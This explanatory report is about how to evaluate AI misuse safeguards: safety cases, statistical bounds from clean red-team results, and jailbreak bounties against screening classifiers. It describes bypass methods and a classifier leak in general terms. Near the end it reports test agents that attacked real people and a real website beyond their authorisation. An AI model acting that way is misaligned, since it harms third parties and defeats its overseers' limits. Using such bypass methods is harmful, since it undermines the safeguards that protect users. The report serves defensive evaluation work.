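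Testers found no vulnerabilities in 15 hours of unplanned attacks on Tolven, while the other techniques found about a hundred. The techniques mostly found different flaws. Static analysis found 199 places in the two systems where an attacker might run code in another user's browser, and no other technique found more than five of these.

The totals are a poor measure of how many things were wrong with the design. Of the 1,321 flaws in OpenEMR, 984 involved database queries, all of which went through one function that didn't check its input properly. A design reviewer might have reported this as a single flaw, and the developer would have known what to fix.

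Planned attacks found the most design flaws, 36 in Tolven and 47 in OpenEMR, whereas unplanned attacks found one. The planners derived their 137 tests from written statements of what such systems should do, which supports using documents to direct tests. However, none of the four techniques was a human design review, so the study can't show how many of these flaws a reviewer would have found by reading alone. The study also involved no learned components like the screening classifier.

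### What reviewers miss

The design documents could not have revealed the most striking flaw that Karger and Schell found in Multics. They wrote a program that tried one of 22 kinds of test on the security hardware every minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. It detected no random failures, but it found a sequence of instructions for which the processor skipped its permission check, although checking every reference was one of the most basic rules of Multics. Honeywell, the manufacturer, indicated informally that its engineers had introduced the error while modifying the MIT computer and had then made the same change everywhere else.

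Reviewers of an online service face the same difficulty with configuration. An engineer might change what happens when the classifier fails during an outage and forget to change it back. The service would then no longer match the design diagram, and reviewers wouldn't know until someone compared the diagram with the live settings.

Undocumented routes are even harder to find, particularly if someone has hidden them. Karger and Schell planted a harmless trap door (a secret way in) in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell then distributed it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report contained a hint about it, but nobody found the trap door until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

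A review can also consist of little more than collecting documents. Austin describes a US certification scheme for health-record systems with 60 security test scripts and 52 "self-attestation" scripts, for which developers only had to supply documents as evidence that they complied. He exploited common vulnerabilities that the scheme's tests would not have detected.

The developer can describe the screening classifier's size, training examples and threshold, but no document states the most important thing, which is the rule it uses to block requests, because the classifier learned that rule from the examples. Reviewers can still use the training data to form hypotheses about where the classifier is weak. If the data contains hardly any examples of one category of forbidden request, testers should spend more of their time on that category.

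Reviewers may also share the designers' assumptions. Suppose everyone involved in the invented service assumes vetted organisations are honest. The reviewer will then carefully check that only vetted accounts reach the planning tool, but never ask how the developer would notice an organisation selling its access.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof replaces the judgement that a design looks right with a mathematical argument that it always meets a stated requirement. For the invented service, the requirement might be:

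> The gateway forwards a request to the planning tool only if the account that sent it is vetted and active at the time of forwarding.

Analysts can often prove a requirement like this by induction. They show that it holds when the service starts, and that if it holds before any action, such as a password reset or a suspension, it also holds afterwards. It must then hold after any number of those actions, including sequences too numerous to test.

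Trying to write the proof can expose flaws. For example, if a server relies on saved results of earlier checks, the analysts could not prove that the requirement still holds after a suspension, and they would see why.

A proof about a model of the design does not show that the code matches the model. A proof about the code closes that gap for the part it covers, but it still depends on assumptions about the hardware. For example, anyone who had proved the Multics software correct would have assumed that the processor checked every reference, but it did not.

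The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can also undermine a proof. In 1974 Karger and Schell pointed out that a malicious compiler could insert a trap door into Multics, and could also insert the code for doing so into new versions of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler. Because of this danger, the Orange Book required developers of A1 systems to build new versions with a compiler under strict control.

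The requirement may also be inadequate. The one above doesn't rule out the nightly copies, or the deputy rule if the service records Carl as vetted once Ben has admitted him. It also doesn't mention the classifier. Analysts could prove separately that the service never releases an answer until the classifier has scored it below the threshold. But without a formal definition of "harmful", which nobody has, they can't prove that every harmful answer scores above the threshold.

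### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

Since design review and testing answer different questions, an AI developer needs some way to combine them. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A simple one for the public tier of the invented service might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
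| Every answer passes through the classifier | Design review, followed by tests of each route | Batch answers that the service releases when the classifier fails |
| Getting usable forbidden answers past the classifier takes an expert weeks | Timed attacks by skilled testers | An attacker who is better than the testers |
| Staff notice the attempts and close the account within days | Unannounced exercises | A route that doesn't appear in the logs |
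| Few people would keep trying after that | Estimates of attackers' numbers and persistence | Someone publishing a technique that others can copy |

The claims in a safety case depend on each other. If the batch route lets answers out unscreened, it doesn't matter how many weeks an expert needs to defeat the classifier. A laboratory that attacked only the classifier could do excellent work and still miss the flaw that invalidates the developer's safety case.

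The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends this sort of argument in its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, and gathers evidence that they are sufficient. It also plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all of this justifies its conclusion.

The Institute's example misuse safety case, from the same year, describes a hypothetical developer that measures how much effort testers need to evade its safeguards, then uses a mathematical model to estimate how far that effort would deter people from misusing the system. A reviewer can challenge this argument without attacking the system. For example, the reviewer could object that paid testers may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive, or that the average effort per attacker would fall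 sharply if the first one to succeed told the rest.

OpenAI distinguishes independent testing, in which outsiders run their own evaluations, from methodology review, in which they assess how the company designed and ran its evaluations. A methodology reviewer might notice that OpenAI had defined a bypass too narrowly or left out a group of users, but would have no test results of their own. They also might not examine the design of the safeguards. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with the sampling or scoring in the invented developer's test plan and never see the list of scheduled jobs.

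## What a count of failed attacks supports

If testers send 2,000 prompts and none gets past the safeguards, they may have shown that successful attacks are rare, but not that they are impossible. They can calculate how rare if they drew the prompts at random from a defined population and the result of one prompt did not affect the others.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose each prompt has the same chance p of getting through. One prompt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n prompts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

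(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent attacks all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate at 95% confidence is the rate at which that would happen one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

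For the invented service, 3/2,000 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.15% on the success rate, or one prompt in 667. Attackers can try more than once, though. If the rate were 0.15%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9985^1,000, or about 78%.

The 78% figure is pessimistic because it treats the highest rate that the test leaves open as the true one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in further calculations to be conservative may backfire. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) offers an alternative for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of no failure in a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count attempts instead of hours, the probability that the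 next 1,000 attempts all fail is 2,000/3,000. That leaves a one in three chance that at least one succeeds, which is still high for a service whose developer "found no bypass".

### When a clean result is informative

An unrefereed July 2026 preprint from a security vendor's laboratory calculates how much a test with no successful attacks should change a reader's mind. Its author concedes that the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

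One of its examples is AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 test prompts. Zero failures in 520 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. The table also includes the invented developer's 2,000 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
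|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Practically zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 13.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 299,572 |

The preprint's main tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Suppose that an unacceptable service fails at rate p and an acceptable one fails half as often. If n prompts produce no failures, the ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, 2,000 prompts without a failure give a ratio of 0.37, so the result is 2.7 times as likely if the service is acceptable. A reader who initially thought the two services equally likely would put the chance of an unacceptable service at 27%.

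If p is one in 100, the same clean result is almost 24,000 times as likely from the acceptable service as from the unacceptable one, which should convince nearly anyone. If p is one in 10,000, it is only 1.1 times as likely, so the reader learns almost nothing.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unacceptable service is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000. The preprint treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone can feasibly run, which puts the limit for this regulator at a failure rate of roughly one in 11,000. For anything rarer, she would need other evidence. A richer laboratory could run more prompts, but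 ten times as many would only extend the limit to failures ten times as rare.

Where clean results are informative, enough of them can outweigh a failure. Under these hypotheses, a single failure is only twice as likely to come from the unacceptable service as from the acceptable one. If the unacceptable service fails on one prompt in 1,000, a clean run of 1,386 prompts outweighs that failure. This applies to claims about failure rates, not to a claim that no bypass exists.

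The preprint applies these standards to eight public sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound the failure rate at one in 100, but the largest has 2,100, too few for a bound of one in 1,000. Comparing two systems takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version of a system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new filter has cut failures from one in 100 to one in 200. They also have to measure the same thing both times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) uses examples from well-cited studies to show how comparisons of attack success rates can fail to do this.

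### What counts as one trial

A set of 2,000 prompts counts as 2,000 trials only if the prompts are independent. Testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and a classifier that blocks one version of a template will probably block most of the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the invented laboratory made its 2,000 prompts from 80 templates, 25 from each, with a modest correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the prompts carry about as much information as 588 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to roughly 0.5%. If all the prompts from a template always gave the same result, the 2,000 prompts would count as only 80 trials, and the bound would be 3.7%. The design-effect correction is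 approximate, and the preprint recommends a statistical model of the dependence for a published figure.

Testers can also count one thing and make a claim about another. The model card that Anthropic published for its Claude models in July 2023 reports that four of 328 prompts drew an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The failure rate per answer would be more useful, since users receive answers, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

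In an adaptive campaign, testers use each answer to decide what to try next. The prompts are therefore neither independent nor drawn from a fixed population, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. For a second trial, different testers must start without knowing what the first ones learned. If the invented laboratory's 300 expert hours were a single campaign, n is 1 and the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out only a success rate above 95% for such campaigns. Five separate campaigns without a success would lower the bound to 45%.

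Skilled attackers can be at least as useful as a long list of prompts. The preprint illustrates this with made-up rates, in which a campaign defeats a weak system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against the acceptable system as against the weak one, and five failed campaigns are 59,049 times as likely. But if the campaign would also defeat 85% of acceptable systems, five failures are only 7.6 times as likely. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the attack separates weak systems from acceptable ones, which is different from how often it succeeds.

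### Trying the testers on a weak system

Nobody can judge what a campaign with no successful attacks shows without knowing how often the same testers would have defeated an inadequate system. The testers can find out by attacking a positive control, a system already known to be weak. For example, the hypothetical laboratory could attack a copy of the service that uses an old classifier others have beaten.

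Testers' failure against a new classifier is stronger evidence that it works if the same testers usually defeat the old one. If they defeat the old one in nine campaigns out of ten, a campaign with no successful attack is at most 10 times as likely to come from an unbreakable service as from one protected by the old classifier. If they succeed in only two out of ten, that ratio is at most 1.25. According to the preprint, laboratories routinely build weak reference systems like the old classifier, but almost none publish the success rate against them.

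The control has to resemble the real target, or the testers may be good at exploiting a weakness that the target is unlikely to have. The preprint also notes that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A success rate measured on the control would then overstate the testers' chances against the target.

The method of scoring answers needs a similar check. Testers who send thousands of prompts usually use software, often another language model, to decide which answers count as failures. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. If the invented laboratory's software recognised only half of the usable forbidden answers, the bound of 0.15% would apply only to recognised failures, and the bound on all failures would be about 0.3%. The laboratory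 could detect this by having the software score some answers that experts had already judged to be failures.

### Attackers who choose their own inputs

The bound applies to the population that the test prompts came from. Suppose one in a million ways of wording a forbidden request defeats the invented service's classifier. A random sample of 2,000 wordings would contain no successful ones 99.8% of the time. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it every time, so the classifier's failure rate against that attacker is close to 100%. The two rates differ because random sampling and deliberate search pick different prompts, so a larger random sample still wouldn't measure the failure rate against the attacker.

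Test results apply to attackers only if the prompts resemble what attackers would send. The preprint compares two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. The preprint's author knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. A developer could use its own logs, but these won't contain techniques nobody has tried yet.

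*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming (testing by attack) of language models, as currently practised, cannot give "any quantifiable results about risks or dangers". This is too sweeping, because testing a random sample of prompts does quantify the risk from similar prompts. The statement is much closer to the truth when a few experts improvise attacks for three weeks. Most published claims don't let a reader tell which kind of testing took place.

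### What testers would have to report

The preprint proposes a template for reporting clean results, to be filled in separately for each kind of harm. The invented claim includes very little of the information the template's main fields require.

| Field in the template | What the invented claim provides |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm and the threat it represents | Nothing |
| Fixed list of prompts or adaptive campaign | Unclear, since the claim gives both prompts and expert hours |
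| Unit of trial and number of independent trials | 2,000 prompts, perhaps closely related |
| Number of failures in the same unit | None, by an unstated criterion |
| Answers drawn per prompt | Nothing |
| Correlation between related prompts | Nothing |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | Not stated; 0.15% if the prompts were independent |
| Success rates against a weak system and an acceptable one | Nothing |
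| Resemblance of the prompts to real use and real attacks | Nothing |
| Success rate of kinds of attack held back from development | Nothing |

If a harm is too rare for any feasible test, the developer says so in the template and names the other evidence it relies on. Most of the remaining fields would take little work to fill in, because the laboratory already has the information. The exception is the success rates against weak and acceptable systems, which would take a lot of work to obtain.

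The preprint's preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm. None of the nine disclosures gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret the count.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactor software faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago. Civil aircraft systems have to keep catastrophic failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for a given period without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion.

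In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered running many copies of a system at once. If the system had a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Other evidence helps less than engineers tend to hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if someone can test a system for only a thousand hours but wants to believe it will typically run for a million without failure, they essentially have to believe this before the test starts. A good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer whose last ten classifiers all met their target would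 still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it with the eleventh.

Repairs are another problem, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. If the hypothetical developer repaired its classifier on the last day of the test, most of the 2,000 prompts were run on a version that is no longer in use.

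An AI service can answer thousands of prompts in the time a flight computer needs for one realistic flight, so running time is less of an obstacle. But testers would need about three million independent prompts to bring the bound down to one in a million, all resembling real attacks, and a reliable verdict on each answer. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and noted a similar shift in their own field. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the means of judging the results could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had read into their work. What testers can establish depends on the system and how much evidence they can gather.

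Developers who can't test for a very low failure rate may try to calculate one from the failure rates of several layers of protection. Suppose the invented classifier misses one forbidden request in 100, and the model answers one in 100 of those it receives. One forbidden request in 10,000 then gets an answer if the two fail independently, but the rate is one in 100 if the same wordings defeat both. Even programs written by separate teams can be expected to share some failures, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

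Testing the layers one at a time will not reveal how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. The hypothetical developer would have to attack both layers together, and would need about 30,000 attack prompts in a row without a success to support its figure of one in 10,000.

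### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A count treats every refused prompt alike, although a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the hundredth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used differences in how readily prompts elicit unwanted behaviour to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They did this either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful answer.

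Most of the risk lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points for the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

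Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on the invented service's model. The tenth-worst prompt has a 10⁻⁶ chance of drawing a forbidden answer, and the worst has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times as rare. If this pattern continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. An attacker with that last prompt would need about 15 tries on average to succeed. Yet if the testers had sent each of their 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have reported zero failures.

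Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. Those forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially effective, because many small chances add up.

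A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, and a line fitted to ten points can shift considerably depending on which test prompts are used. The method also needs a probability for each prompt, which an outside tester with a customer account may be able to estimate only by sending the same prompt many times.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, but they point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model's answers. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, which for the invented laboratory would mean going from 2,000 prompts to two million. They expect the line to hold beyond that range, but it would have to extend nearly three more orders of magnitude to cover a service that handles a billion requests a day.

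## What timed attacks on AI safeguards have found

A count of refused prompts gives little idea of how much work a bypass would take, so some testers instead report how long skilled people took to defeat a safeguard, or how long they tried without success.

### How a timed test runs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the results of two large tests of this kind in early 2025. Both tested screening classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the tests, a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass.

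The organisers of the bounty had participants attack a Claude model while one classifier checked their requests and another checked the answers. The organisers also chose the forbidden requests, ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fixed list gives everyone the same task, but a safeguard could do well on those questions and badly on requests for help with fraud.

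Next they defined success as finding a universal bypass, a single technique that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question, and software gave each answer a point for every expected detail it contained. An answer passed if it earned at least half as many points as one from a model without safeguards.

The hours were harder to count because nobody watched the participants work. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic publicised the conservative end of that range as "over 3,000 hours".

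Participants then report what they found, the developer changes the safeguard, and somebody attacks it again. Customers would probably care most about this last attack, since it's the only one on the version they will use.

### What "no universal bypass in 3,000 hours" asserts

The statement means that a particular group, working that long in total, did not find a technique that met the organisers' definition on that version. It doesn't mean that an attacker would need 3,000 hours. The bounty had 183 active participants, so 3,000 hours averages about 16 hours each, and 4,720 hours about 26. Ten people working full time for two months would also put in roughly 3,000 hours, but each could spend the last 200 building on what they learned in the first 100.

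The time one tester takes to break a safeguard measures something different from the total hours a group spends failing to break one. If a tester finds a bypass after seven hours, a similar person can evidently do it in seven hours. Comparing those seven hours with 3,000 combined hours of failure makes the unbroken safeguard look over 400 times as strong, but nobody knows how long one persistent person would have needed to break it.

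The statement also leaves out partial bypasses. The programmer and blogger Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal bypass, because he thought a technique that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants extracted some harmful information, but they focus on universal bypasses because a non-expert needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right. That reason is good if the attacker is a novice, but much weaker if the attacker is a trained chemist stuck on one step.

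Time is only one part of attack potential, which also scores skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. On the general Common Criteria scale, any attack that takes up to a day gets zero points for time. A ten-minute attack and a seven-hour attack would therefore get different scores only if they differed on another factor, such as the skill required.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks developers' safeguards with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's expert used an already public weakness to get the older system to answer forbidden biological requests in ten minutes. The newer system took over seven hours and a new technique. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest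 picture yet*, describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

Both attacks succeeded, and AISI had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. The improvement was in how long an attack took.

The factor of 40 also compares two different tasks. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an existing attack, excluding the time someone else took to invent it, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new one. If someone published the newer technique, the next attacker might need only minutes. Forcing attackers to invent a technique is still a real gain, since many people who can copy one could not devise one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

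Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric". His other examples show how much it depends on what the testers choose to attack:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
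| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time needed to bypass one model's safeguards varied about 30-fold between kinds of request, nearly as much as it varied between the two systems. A developer could truthfully advertise the five hours even if its safeguards against other misuse could be bypassed in ten minutes. Even within one category, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any bypass.

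A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes improvements in protection mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers. Models whose weights anyone can download remain especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

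Testers' methods also change. Davies said his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so seven hours of testing may achieve more in one year than in the year before. Human hours also now leave out part of the work, because a person can set up an automated search and leave a computer to run it. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Results given in human hours should therefore also include the computing time and the number of queries.

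### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal bypass, but someone found one during the week-long public demonstration that the company ran afterwards. The table combines figures from Sharma and colleagues with those in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that the company updated during the demonstration.

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
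|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 (central estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 |
| Hours per active participant | 16 to 26 | 11 |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 | $55,000 in total, shared by four winners |
| Universal bypasses | None | One, plus one borderline case |

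The bounty tested prototype classifiers that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run for Anthropic to sensibly deploy them. Stricter safeguards are easier to defend, and a classifier that blocked every request would withstand any number of hours of attack. A null result therefore shows little unless the rate at which the safeguard refuses ordinary users is also known.

Anthropic then trained improved classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. These raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing had been on the prototype. The company's evidence that the improved classifiers were about as robust came from 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that got through from 86% to 4.4%, or around 440 prompts.

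Anthropic does not specify which classifiers it used in the demonstration, though the topic matches the improved version. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal bypass. Another came close, but had to feed the system parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but not through a single technique that met the contest's definition.

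Judging the attempts took time. The Decoder quotes a 9 February post in which Anthropic's Jan Leike reported that someone had passed all eight levels after about 3,700 hours, but that nobody had yet found a universal bypass. Four days later, Anthropic announced that someone had found one, and gave the same estimate of 3,700 hours. Both statements could have been correct when made, but a customer who relied only on the first would have wrongly concluded that there was still no known universal bypass.

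The demonstration doesn't prove that its classifiers were weaker than the prototype. If universal bypasses turned up at random, once per 3,700 hours on average, the bounty would have had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720. The two tests also differed in topic, number of questions, prizes and participants, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results came from the change of version.

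Anthropic argues that two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Software told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, though in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. These points are fair, but a real attacker could continue past seven days and wouldn't have to tell Anthropic about a success.

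Another participant in the bounty seemed to have found a universal bypass, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software. After the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which had worked, but the service that people use had failed. A design reviewer who checked what happens after an answer is flagged might have found the mistake without attacking anything.

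### Finding, fixing and testing again

Davies says AISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, and found, reported and helped to fix a number of attacks in both cases. Anthropic says AISI attacked other prototype versions of its classifiers, so AISI and the bounty participants did not all test the same versions.

Davies gives no results from retests. After a repair, testers could replay the reported attack, which shows only whether that exact attack still works. They could also try close variations, in case the developer blocked only the attack's wording without fixing the weakness. Or they could begin a new search, which is the only way to learn whether the repaired safeguard takes longer to beat. A developer could say "We fixed all reported issues" after any of these tests, or without any retest.

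*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle of attack and repair at Anthropic. The researchers attacked the company's previous system, found two broad kinds of weakness, and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. They then tried to reduce the computation the new design needed. At each stage, participants attacked the new system.

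They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Reported time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
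| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |

On the final system, participants spent a combined total of more than 1,700 hours and found no universal bypass. This total doesn't continue a steady rise from the earlier figures of 27 and 100 hours, because those are the hours that individual people reported needing to succeed, and the 100 is a single case. The definition of a bypass also changed. For the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the final system, they claim that no attack got answers of comparable detail to all eight questions, which would still be true if an attack had got half the detail.

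The combined classifier's lower rate of vulnerabilities per query is also only weak evidence that it was harder to beat. If both systems had been equally easy to beat and each discovery independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that two or fewer of the 15 discoveries would come from the combined classifier's 226,000 queries. The change may well have helped, and there is a sensible reason to expect it to, but two discoveries are too few to measure by how much.

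No bounty participant found a universal bypass of the two-stage version that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal bypasses, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who had relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the safeguard. For the same reason, how much weight the 1,700 hours deserve depends on whether experts with similar tools attacked the final system, and for how long.

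### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some independent tests deliberately leave out the safeguards. If a classifier blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, testers don't learn whether the model could have helped. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside evaluators therefore test its models with lowered safeguards, to measure underlying capability rather than ordinary public behavior.

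Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 attack tasks without its classifiers. That result indicates how much harm the classifiers have to prevent, but with them on, the model might complete 2 tasks or 58. To measure protection, testers would have to rerun the tasks with the safeguards on while people try to get past them. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a government institute tested its model before release, even if the institute tested none of the safeguards.

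OpenAI published its explanation in August 2026, after two such tests went wrong. AISI had asked AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, to break into a simulated network. It had switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI counts 19 separate events, two involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

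The other test took place at Irregular, a security company. Its staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site.

OpenAI correctly points out that these conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The incidents therefore show neither that the public service would have allowed the same behaviour nor that the missing classifiers would have stopped it. They do reveal failures in the testers' own boundaries. AISI had authorised attacks only inside the simulation, but it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and its intention alone did not restrict their access. Irregular had relied on isolation that was not in place.

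The failures also interrupted independent testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October.

### When a restricted tool can be rebuilt

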